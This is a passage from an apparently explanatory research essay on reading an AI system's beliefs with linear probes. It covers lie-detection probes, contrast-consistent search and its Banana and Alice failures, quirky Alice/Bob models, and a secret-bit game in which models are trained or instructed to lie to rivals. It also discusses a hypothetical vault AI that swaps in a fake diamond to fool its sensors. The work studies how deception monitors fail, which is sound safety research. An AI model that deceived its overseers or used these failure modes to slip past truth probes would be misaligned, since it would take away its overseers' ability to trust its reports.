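Disagreement cases also need to be hard enough. Suppose the network encodes its belief with strength α = 1 on easy questions but only α = 0.2 on hard ones, and that *c* always has strength 2. The training set includes easy and hard agreement cases, but only easy disagreement cases, because people can't label the hard ones. A probe that used only the belief would need a weight of 5 on *u* to reach the margin on hard questions. The smallest weights that reach the margin on every training example are about 1.67 on *u* and 0.33 on *v*. With these weights, the probe labels the whole training set correctly, including the easy disagreement cases, but on a hard disagreement case it scores 0.2 × 1.67 − 2 × 0.33, or about −0.33, and gives the wrong answer.

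*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves a general result of this type. It starts from a probe that uses only the intended concept's features and classifies every example correctly. If some other feature separates the classes on the examples closest to that probe's boundary, the widest-margin probe will give weight to that feature as well, even though this can't improve accuracy. The proof assumes that the concept and the other feature occupy separate parts of the activations, which ought to make the probe's task easier. Matching the belief on the hardest examples is therefore enough for the correlated state to produce a mixture, whereas premise 2 requires a match on all the training data.

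Nagarajan and colleagues calculate how heavily a probe can rely on an unreliable feature. They compare the size of the weights that reliable features alone would need to fit just the disagreement cases with the size they would need to fit all the data. If the disagreement cases need weights only a hundredth as large, the trained probe puts a weight of at least 0.8 on the unreliable feature, on a scale where that feature is +1 or −1. Reversing the feature then changes the score by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify any example that only just reached the margin of 1.

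### Disagreement cases in language models

Von Klinski and colleagues tested both the failure and the remedy on lie-detection probes from earlier research. They defined a model's default belief as the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie. They built datasets in which the true answer conflicts with something that usually accompanies truth. In one, worked examples reward false answers, which makes the false answer more likely. In another, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but may or may not voice it. In the last, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, but the correct choice is in round brackets, "(13)", and the false one is in square brackets, "[11]".

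They also placed the assistant's true answers and the characters' false answers after the same character prompt, so that the prompt no longer indicated the label. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones on these four tests, for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data for the probe | Same character prompt | False answer is likelier | Character believes the false answer | False answer has the right format |
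|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Role-plays with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Facts stated after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
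| New probe, with forced false answers added | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, the five earlier probes in the table scored between 0.86 and 0.94. On the format test, they all scored below chance. Of the other earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues tried, only one did not score below chance, and its direction was already the reverse of what one would expect. The format test is the most convincing of the four as evidence about belief, because a request for square brackets is very unlikely to change what the model believes about 7 + 6, whereas a character prompt might change its beliefs.

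The new probe in the last row was trained on simple true and false statements, like the probe in the first row, and on questions where the system prompt orders the model to answer wrongly. Von Klinski and colleagues inserted both the right and the wrong answer to each question and labelled each by its truth. When ordered to answer wrongly, the model assigned more than 99% of the probability to the wrong answer, so these examples separate truth from both likelihood and obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data with the conflicts in the last three columns in mind, so the perfect scores there are expected. The score of 0.976 under character prompts is better evidence that the remedy works, because the training data contained no such characters.

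But the remedy covers only the correlates the researchers thought of. On Google's Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three specially built conflicts but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. The cause was probably another correlate, which von Klinski and colleagues have not identified.

### How labelling errors favor the wrong state

The calculations so far assume correct labels. Suppose that people mislabel 1% of 10,000 items because they hold a mistaken opinion about them, while the AI system has all of them right. A readout of human opinion fits every label. A readout of the system's belief misses 100 of them. If the belief readout states its answers with 99% confidence, which is the best it can do, its average loss under logistic regression is

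$$-(0.99 \ln 0.99 + 0.01 \ln 0.01) \approx 0.056$$

The loss of the opinion readout can approach zero. The two no longer tie, and training now favors the wrong one.

In the two-direction model, let *c* be the human opinion that the labels record. On a mislabelled item, the network's belief and *c* disagree and the label matches *c*, so the item has the opposite effect to a correctly labelled disagreement case. The smallest weights that fit all the labels are now 0 on *u* and 1/β on *v*, however strongly the network encodes its belief. With a penalty or a short training run, the probe keeps some weight on the belief, as it did on the correlated state before.

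Random labeling errors do much less harm, because no internal state predicts them. *SIMIT* (2026) cites a 2013 result by Natarajan and colleagues that label noise unrelated to the input leaves the best solution unchanged, even at substantial rates. Errors concentrated on inputs the model already gets wrong reinforce its mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) uses linear probes to compare wrong labels from a weaker model with random changes to correct labels. The weaker model uses a subset of the stronger model's features, so the probe can imitate its wrong labels exactly. The structure of the errors mattered a great deal, as well as their number.

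A probe can imitate most human labelling errors. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that these errors correlate with the text being labelled, so a model may learn them. After training, losses on human errors overlapped considerably with losses on correct labels, while losses on random errors were clearly higher. This overlap also makes human errors harder to find and remove.

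Christiano and colleagues accept that any systematic error allows a human simulator to beat the direct translator. They hope to make training favour the direct translator strongly enough to tolerate a few errors. If 10,000 examples were enough to learn the direct translator, they think an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be acceptable. An error rate of 1% is a hundred times that limit. They suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident it is worse than an alternative, training a second AI to point out how the labellers might be mistaken, and rechecking the few examples that affect the reporter most.

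Some of these measures also remove useful data. The items that people are unsure about are often the ones on which their opinion differs from the system's belief. Leaving them out removes mislabelled disagreement cases, but also the correctly labelled ones that would count against the human simulator. The two reporters are then tied again, which is why Christiano and colleagues treat labelling errors as secondary.

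The same problem occurs when the labels are right but the system has false beliefs, as in the example of the uncle whose advice is more accurate when reversed.

### When the readout fails and when it is safe

The two-direction model gives an exact condition for an error. Let α′ and β′ be the strengths of the belief and the correlated state on a new input, and let *p* and *q* be the probe's weights on them, neither of them negative. The probe gives the wrong answer when

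$$c \neq b \quad \text{and} \quad \beta' q > \alpha' p$$

Both conditions must hold for the same input. A probe can put most of its weight on the wrong state and never make a mistake. It can also get some disagreement cases right while failing on others where the belief signal is weaker.

Failure is therefore most likely under these conditions:

- The training examples come from one kind of situation, and another state predicts their labels, at least on the hardest examples.
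- The network encodes that state strongly at the layer that the probe reads, or labelling errors match it.
- Someone or something in deployment selects for disagreement, such as a planner that searches for plans the readout approves, or a user who asks the model to play a character.

A readout is safe if it gives the correlated state no weight, or too little to outweigh the belief on any input it will be used on. Training on correctly labelled cases where the belief and the correlated state disagree can achieve this, if there are enough of them for the fitting method and they are as hard as those in deployment. Reading from a layer where the network has computed the belief but encodes the other state only weakly would also work, although finding such a layer usually requires disagreement cases too.

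A readout also gives correct answers when *b* and *c* still agree, however different the new inputs look. If *c = b*, the score is *b*(α′*p* + β′*q*), which has the right sign as long as at least one state with weight in the probe is still present, even if both signals fade to a tenth of their former strength. For example, a probe that tracks plausibility and was fitted on English sentences about cities could work perfectly on French sentences about rivers, if the plausible sentences are still the true ones and the model encodes plausibility the same way in both languages. The same probe would start to fail on English sentences about cities once they included surprising truths.

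## Simulated observers, characters and sub-agents

Some states that correlate with a system's beliefs are especially hard to tell apart from them because they are also beliefs, held by a person or machine the system is modelling or by one of the system's own parts. Such a state can be accurate and coherent on every subject the system knows about, so most of the criteria for belief can't rule it out.

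### An observer who usually agrees with the system

To stop a thief, the SmartVault's AI might keep track of what the thief thinks is happening, what a guard thinks, and what other thieves might conclude later. A very careful AI might also work out what another advanced AI would believe from the same sensors. A reporter that read the thief's view would soon make mistakes in training, because thieves don't know about every alarm. But the imagined AI sees the same data and reasons just as well, so its view could match the SmartVault AI's on every training example.

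The human simulator must compute what a person would conclude from the video. A reporter that reads a modelled observer needs less computation, because the system has already computed the observer's view. Labels from better-informed people would help only if those people knew something the observer doesn't.

The observer can see the sensor readings but not the system's plans. Suppose the system moves the diamond to a hidden safe and leaves a copy that produces the expected reading on every sensor. The observer would think the diamond was still on the pedestal, and a reporter that reads the observer's view would give the same wrong answer. The system uses that view to predict how an observer would react, but it tracks the diamond in a different state. Such a reporter is most likely to fail when the system does something its sensors don't record, which is also when people most need a correct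 answer.

### A view that depends on several parts

A system's view might also depend on several sub-agents, each with its own opinion. When the US Senate was evenly split in 2021 and 2022, asking Senator Joe Manchin was a good way to find out what the Senate would do. It became less reliable after his party gained a seat. Similarly, a probe that reads one sub-agent could work while that sub-agent usually agrees with the whole system, then fail when conditions change and they disagree.

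Suppose the vault's AI has three parts. One monitors the camera feed, one reads a scale under the pedestal, and one checks the door log. Each votes on whether the diamond is still there, and the system acts on the majority.

| Case | Camera part | Scale part | Door part | System's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: diamond safe | here | here | here | here |
| Training: diamond safe, scale faulty | here | gone | here | here |
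| Training: diamond safe, false entry in door log | here | here | gone | here |
| Training: open theft | gone | gone | gone | gone |
| Deployment: theft behind a looped camera feed | **here** | gone | gone | **gone** |

The camera part agrees with the majority in all the training cases and is outvoted in the last row. Call the three votes *a*, *b* and *c*, each +1 for "here" and −1 for "gone", and suppose the network encodes them equally strongly along perpendicular directions. A linear probe's score is then *w₁a + w₂b + w₃c*. Look again for the smallest weights that put every training example at least 1 on the correct side of zero. The two rows with a fault require

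$$w_1 - w_2 + w_3 \ge 1 \quad \text{and} \quad w_1 + w_2 - w_3 \ge 1$$

Adding these gives *w₁* ≥ 1. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 satisfy every training row, so the probe uses only the camera part. In the last row its score is +1, which stands for "the diamond is here".

If the three parts had always agreed in training, the smallest weights would have been 1/3 each, which is the majority rule and gets the last row right. The faults made the training data more varied, but they made the probe worse by training it to discount the scale and the door log. Adding the last row to the training set, with the correct label, changes the weights to 1, 1 and 1, which restores the majority rule.

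The network may also encode the result of the vote along a fourth direction. The probe then splits its weight between the result and the camera part's vote, as in the two-direction model. It gets the last row right only if the network encodes the result more strongly than the camera part's vote.

An experiment on the network's internals could also mislead. In the two rows with a fault, the vote is two to one, so reversing the camera part's vote would reverse the system's view. The camera part therefore meets Harding's use condition in those cases, even though its vote is not itself the system's view. The two can be told apart only in cases where the camera part is outvoted.

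A reporter that uses all three parts can still combine them wrongly. If the parts put the chance that the diamond is here at 95%, 40% and 40%, a reporter that averages them would get 58% and answer "here", while one that follows the majority would answer "gone". Averaging and majority vote could both fit every training example.

### Evidence that language models track what characters believe

Researchers have studied how language models represent observers and characters more than they have studied sub-agents. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) examined the internal activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct as it processed short stories. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers paired each version with a statement about the pitcher and labelled the statement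 twice, once by what Noor believes and once by what an all-knowing observer would believe.

| Version | Statement | Noor believes it | The observer believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
| Noor doesn't see it | The pitcher contains almond milk | no | yes |
| Noor doesn't see it | The pitcher contains oat milk | yes | no |

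They fitted a separate logistic regression for each set of labels on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token position to another. Probes on many heads accurately predicted the observer's belief. For the protagonist's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate on held-out examples. Some heads contained enough information to recover both beliefs at once.

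If the protagonist had seen the change in every training story, the two sets of labels would have been identical. A probe fitted on them could have tracked either belief, and the stories in which the protagonist misses the change would have been the disagreement cases.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether these states affect the model's answers. They pushed the activations of selected attention heads in the direction that represents "the protagonist believes this and the observer doesn't". Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. Pushing in random directions made almost no difference. The same directions also raised accuracy on false-belief stories from 30% to 40% when the question was what the protagonist would do next.

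The evidence from a second model, DeepSeek-7B, is weaker. Accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories for which the model got both versions right barely rose, from 37% to 38%. The intervention may mostly have made the model favor one kind of answer.

Zhu and colleagues interpret the observer's belief as the model's own. They may be right, but the stories can't confirm it, because the facts of the story, the model's view of them and the view of an imagined all-knowing narrator always match. The experiment separates a character's belief from the truth within the story, but it doesn't separate the model's belief from that of a perfectly informed observer, which is the harder case in the vault.

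Later work has mostly supported the basic finding. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Bortoletto and colleagues found in 2024 that models represent beliefs more reliably when they are larger and have been tuned to follow instructions. Changes in wording that shouldn't matter disrupted representations of other people's beliefs much more than representations of the all-knowing view. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applies the same pair of probes to LLaVA-Next-Video, which takes in both video and text, and again finds heads from which a linear probe can read beliefs.

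In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) question whether the states are specifically about minds. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found a group of attention heads in the middle layers that tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and a separate group in later layers that retrieves the answer. They attribute much of the model's success to general mechanisms that would apply equally to an out-of-date photograph. They leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to belief.

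If so, a probe for Noor's belief may be tracking a combination of two simpler facts, what is in the pitcher and whether Noor's information is out of date. The risk to a truth probe is the same either way, because the combination matches the truth whenever the protagonist's information is up to date.

### Searching for beliefs without labels

Many of the problems so far come from labels, which record what people think is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They argued that few other features in a language model are likely to share the logical structure of truth, so searching for that structure might find the model's latent knowledge.

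The method starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes a contrast pair for each, with one copy answered "Yes" and the other "No". The researchers record the model's activations for both copies. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" copies from each "Yes" copy, and do the same for the "No" copies, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each copy a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

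$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises inconsistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalises a lack of confidence. Without it, a probe that always output 0.5 would have a loss of 0. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The final answer is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which is 0.85 for the first probe.

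The loss doesn't determine whether a high score means "yes" or "no". In their tests, Burns and colleagues tried both readings and kept the more accurate one, so they did use labels for that one choice.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment to balance the two answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried starting the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on UnifiedQA rose from 82.1% to 83.8% with the same change, which suggests that the probe was reading something other than the answer the model was about to give.

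### Any yes-or-no feature can minimise the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't distinguish knowledge from anything else. Let *h* be any feature that assigns each question *q* a 1 or a 0, such as whether the question contains the letter z. Consider a probe that outputs *p*⁺ = *h(q)* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h(q)*. The two terms of its loss are

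$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 = [h - h]^2 = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \min(h,\, 1 - h)^2 = 0$$

The second is zero because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0. A sum of squares can't be negative, so no probe can do better. The probe's final answer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[h + (1 - (1 - h))\big] = h$$

so it reports exactly whether the question contains a z.

Their second theorem covers probes whose outputs fall between 0 and 1. It uses a corrected loss that treats outputs near 1 and near 0 alike. Replacing both of a probe's outputs *p* with 1 − *p* on any set of questions reverses its answers to those questions but leaves the loss unchanged. For example, a pair of outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8. One can therefore turn any CCS probe into a probe for any other yes-or-no feature without changing its loss.

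Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems show only that such probes exist as mathematical functions, not that a linear probe can compute them or that training will find them. Suppose half the texts end in the word "Banana" and the other half in "Shed". A probe that only detected "Banana" would give the "Yes" and "No" copies of a question the same output, and its consistency term would be as bad as possible. The probe in the proof has to output 1 for "Yes" with "Banana" and for "No" with "Shed", and 0 for the other two combinations. A linear probe can do this only if the network encodes this distinction along some direction.

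However, the intended probe needs the same kind of direction. To follow the truth, it must output 1 for "Yes" when the correct answer is yes and for "No" when the correct answer is no. Subtracting the averages removes the direction that separates "Yes" from "No" but leaves both combinations. Whether the probe follows the truth or the bananas therefore depends on which combination the network encodes more prominently.

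### The experiments with bananas and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla-70B, a 2022 DeepMind language model. They trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. They also applied two other methods that use no labels to the differences between the two copies' activations. One took the first principal component (PCA), and the other sorted the differences into two clusters (k-means).

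The task was to tell whether a film review was positive or negative, and CCS, PCA and k-means all did well on ordinary prompts. The researchers then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes instead detected which word had been added, and some of the CCS probes did so perfectly. A probe trained with labels still worked, so the activations did contain the information about the reviews.

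The next experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, gave the review, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. It ended with "I think it is" followed by "positive" or "negative". All three methods now predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the reviews. T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

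Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have been tracking Alice's opinion. The prompt has "positive" or "negative" in two places, in Alice's opinion and at the end, and a probe that checked whether the two words matched would give the same results. The prompt also says that everyone copies Alice, so "I think it is positive" is true within the story whenever Alice thinks the review is positive. A probe for truth within the story would therefore give the same results too.

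In a third experiment, the task was to choose the topic of a short text from two options. The prompt never stated Alice's opinion on the text in question. It included worked examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, with the explanation that she always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies, although they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer.

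This result is better evidence that CCS can pick up a character's point of view, because a check for matching words can't explain it. But the prompt ended with 'Alice says "Choice 1"' or 'Alice says "Choice 2"'. Given how Alice behaves, the sentence with the wrong choice is the true one, so a probe that tracked what she would say may have classified the sentence correctly. The experiment therefore shows that CCS doesn't always track what the researchers intended, but not that the probe tracked Alice's belief instead of the model's. The result also didn't carry over to T5-FLAN-XXL, which stayed accurate on companies.

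The researchers also looked for a clearer case, using statements that people with a certain political stance tend to get wrong. They hoped CCS would find a probe that tracked those people's beliefs, but it produced only inconsistent and inaccurate probes.

### What has happened since

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and researchers have learned more about why CCS behaves as it does. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7B with one of the two loss terms removed. Without the confidence term, accuracy on statements about cities fell from 99% to 70%, and it stayed low even when they blocked the trivial solution the term was meant to prevent. Without the consistency term, accuracy was still 98%.

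They argue that a probe can most easily produce confident outputs along directions where the activations vary a lot, so the confidence term favours those directions. This often helps, because researchers build contrast pairs to make truth the main difference between the two copies. When something else varies more, the term favours that instead. Schouten and Bloem propose measuring a direction's consistency relative to how much the data vary along it. This version has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on random starting weights. It can also find several candidate directions and show when a dataset doesn't single one out.

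More recent models have the same weakness. Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, with a note that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The note lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered it by less than 5. They also tested the methods on the factual accuracy of political statements. Every method except combinations of many PCA probes tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. Even a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers made this mistake.

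Some researchers still treat CCS as a way to read beliefs. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) describes its scores as estimates of a model's "latent factual beliefs". The CCS loss alone can't support that interpretation, which needs evidence from disagreement cases. Levinstein and Herrmann's replication, covered in the section on wording, counts against it because CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth.

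*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses historical figures to study whether a model that plays a character comes to believe what the character says. This question belongs with failures that have other causes.

### How many truth-like features there are

Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, accepted in 2022 that a more capable model might represent several truth-like features, such as what the model itself believes and what a human would say. He expected only a few, because a model reading an ordinary question has little reason to work out what, say, Bill Gates would think of it unless the prompt asks. Researchers could therefore find one feature that satisfies the consistency conditions, search for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continue until none were left. Picking out the right one from even 1,024 candidates would take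 only ten more bits of information.

Burns also suggested a way to get some of that information without labels. On questions too hard for any human, the feature for what a human would say should give a probability close to 50%, while the feature for a superhuman model's own belief should give one far from 50%.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Language models can represent many features, and representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps them predict Internet text. These features would be as consistent as the model's own beliefs, so stricter consistency tests would not remove them. Burns's test with hard questions also depends on the rival view being a human's. If the model represents what another superhuman system would think, the represented answers would be just as confident as the model's own.

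Neither side has counted such features. The results from Noor's story are some evidence for the skeptics, since a small model represented a character's view without being told to. But the story was about what the character had seen, so the results don't show that a model keeps track of many people's opinions when a question mentions nobody. An argument from simplicity favors Burns. If a model stores its own belief along a single direction but has to compute other people's views in several steps, a simple probe may be able to read only the model's own belief.

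The number of features a probe could track may matter less than how closely those features resemble the belief. Twenty yes-or-no questions could single out one feature among a million if each question ruled out half the remaining features. But if a modelled observer rarely disagrees with the system, a random set of questions may include none on which the two disagree. Researchers would also need to know the right answers to the questions on which they disagree, and the observer might know more than the researchers do.

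A more radical objection, raised in forum discussions of the Chinchilla experiments, is that the model has no beliefs of its own for a probe to find. Chinchilla is a base model, trained only to predict text, almost all of it written by humans. On this view, it contains only simulated humans. The closest thing to its own knowledge would be a kind of average human opinion, which it adjusts to suit whoever is supposed to be writing. Further training to act as an assistant might create a character with settled beliefs, but a base model has no such character.

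The usual reply is that predicting text requires keeping track of facts as well as opinions. To continue Noor's story, a model must expect Noor to announce an oat milk cappuccino and the customer to taste almonds. It is simpler to represent what is in the pitcher once and derive each character's view from it than to represent a separate world for each character. The existence of heads that track the all-knowing view is consistent with this.

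Defenders of the objection can accept the reply and still deny that these facts are anyone's beliefs. They can argue that the model has no point of view of its own and will use Catholic doctrine or vampire lore in the same way when the text calls for it. On the definition of belief used here, these facts differ from doctrine or lore in how widely the model relies on them. It would use vampire lore only in stories with vampires, but would rely on wood being flammable in nearly every text. Reliance that broad makes a state a good candidate for belief, even in a base model. But breadth is a matter of degree, and a probe trained on a single kind of text can't measure it.

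## The truth and the answer the model is expected to give

One correlate of belief that doesn't involve simulated observers is the answer the model is about to give, which matches the truth until the model starts to lie. Two groups of experiments got nearly opposite results when they trained models to answer wrongly in one kind of context and tested probes fitted in the other kind.

### Alice, Bob and 96 "quirky" models

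In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models. Every prompt names a character. The training text gives the correct answer when the character is Alice and follows a wrong but fairly plausible rule when it is Bob.

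| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Does the result equal the true sum with its first digit raised by one? |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Is it the region's largest city? |
| Is this review positive? | Does it contain any of 2,000 positive words? |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Is its longitude greater than zero? |

A model trained on the sums should reject "351 + 402 = 853" for Alice and accept it for Bob. Alice and Bob often agree, because Bob's answers aren't simply the reverse of Alice's.

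Mallen and colleagues fitted linear probes on Alice's prompts only. They point out that this training could be a search for the correct answer or for "what the model will output". They then ran the probes on Bob's prompts, where a probe for the output would start to make Bob's mistakes. They measured how much of the gap between the two outcomes a probe recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

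*A* is the probe's AUROC for the correct answers on Bob's prompts. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts. A probe that only repeats Bob's answers therefore recovers none of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. An ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt recovered 81%. In a harder test, probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions were tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method then had an AUROC of 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered 75% of the gap, calculated before rounding. These results are the main evidence that a probe can generalize as intended, because the training labels fitted the output and the truth equally well, yet the probes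 mostly followed the truth. Performance varied, though, with the best method recovering 92% of the gap on reviews but only 40% on science questions.

The choice of layer made a large difference. Probes on middle layers usually gave the correct answer in Bob's contexts, while those on later layers were less predictable and sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose AUROC on Alice's prompts, minus 0.5, was at least 95% of the best layer's. If the best layer scores 0.90, for example, the rule selects the first layer to reach 0.88. This rule requires no labels from Bob's prompts. The later probes failed because they tracked something other than the correct answer, which was still present even in the last layer. A probe trained there on Bob's prompts with correct labels scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's.

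Before the experiments, the researchers considered that a model might represent only what the character in the prompt would say, in which case a probe reading that representation could not have recovered the truth from Bob's prompts. They also tested the reverse transfer, and probes fitted to Bob's answers on his own prompts kept following his rules on Alice's. They take this as evidence that the model represents both characters' answers in both contexts. It is weaker evidence than the transfer from Alice to Bob, because many of Bob's rules depend on simple features of the text, such as whether a review contains a positive word, and a model may represent those features regardless of who is answering.

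CCS and a related method based on principal components rarely followed the model's output, but they were less accurate overall. In the harder test, each recovered 54% of the gap. Since neither method needs labels to find its direction, the researchers could also fit them on all the prompts, including Bob's. Doing so lowered the share recovered to 15% for CCS and 36% for the other method, so the main advantage of not needing labels disappeared.

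### Detecting Bob without examples of Bob

A monitor might only need to know when to distrust an answer. Mallen and colleagues collected the probe scores from all layers into one list *x* for each prompt. They fitted a normal distribution, with average *μ* and covariance *Σ*, to the lists from Alice's easy questions, and measured how unusual a new list was by its distance from that average:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

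Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the scores rarely vary. For the best probes, the distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95, although the detector's training data contained no untruthful answers.

Part of this success may come from the change of name in the prompt. On the questions about capitals, the models hardly learned Bob's errors, yet the detector built on ordinary logistic regression still scored 0.85. When a real model begins to answer untruthfully, its prompt may contain no such sign. Mallen and colleagues also describe a case that their design leaves out, in which a model always uses a process that doesn't track the truth but gives wrong answers only on questions that people can't check. The training data would then contain no examples of a truthful process for a probe to find or for a detector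 to treat as normal.

### Four labels in the secret-bit game

Bob's errors depend on the kind of question, so it is hard to say exactly what a failing probe detects. Jayabahu's game is much simpler. In the main version, the prompt also contains a code, such as "L" for 0 and "K" for 1, and the model answers with one letter. The letters and their meanings change from trial to trial. Suppose the secret bit is 1 and the code is the one just given.

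| Label | Meaning | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| True bit | the value in the system prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | the true bit for an ally, its reverse for a rival | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | 0 if it comes first in the alphabet, 1 if second | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Emitted answer | the model's letter, converted back to a bit | depends on the model | depends on the model |

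If the model answered with a digit, the next token would always match the prescribed answer, and a probe close to the output might just read the token. The changing codes rule this out, because the letter varies independently of the answer even on ally trials. The true bit and the prescribed answer are still identical on every ally trial, and this is the perfect aliasing that Jayabahu set out to study.

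A truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe fitted on ally trials are therefore the same probe, since they have the same inputs and the same labels. Let *s₁* be its score on a random rival trial where the true bit is 1, and *s₀* its score on one where the bit is 0. As a truth probe, its AUROC is

$$A_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

On rival trials the prescribed answer is the reverse of the bit, so the two groups trade places:

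$$A_{\text{prescribed}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

One score must be higher than the other or they must be equal, so the probabilities add up to 1 and

$$A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

An AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is the same result as an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. This equivalence holds for any ally-fitted probe, so we can't use it to predict whether a probe will track the truth or the prescribed answer.

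### Which models produced reversed probes

Jayabahu tested several models, some trained by reinforcement learning and some instructed to lie to rivals. All the probes in the table read the last layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained (average of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
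| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models learned to give rivals a fixed answer regardless of the bit. Llama always answered "1" and Mistral always answered "0". The bit is 1 about half the time, so about half of these answers were false by chance, which can look like occasional lying. Both models still answered allies truthfully.

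In the models that always gave the same answer, the ally-fitted probes mostly followed the truth. A probe that followed the emitted answer would have scored about 0.5, because that answer never changed. The rules of the game still defined the prescribed answer as the reverse of the bit, but these models didn't have to compute it, so they may have had no internal state representing it for a probe to read. If this explanation is right, a probe is reversed only when the model computes the opposite of the truth. Jayabahu didn't test this directly. A direct test would compare a reversed probe with both the prescribed and the emitted answer on trials where the model makes a mistake.

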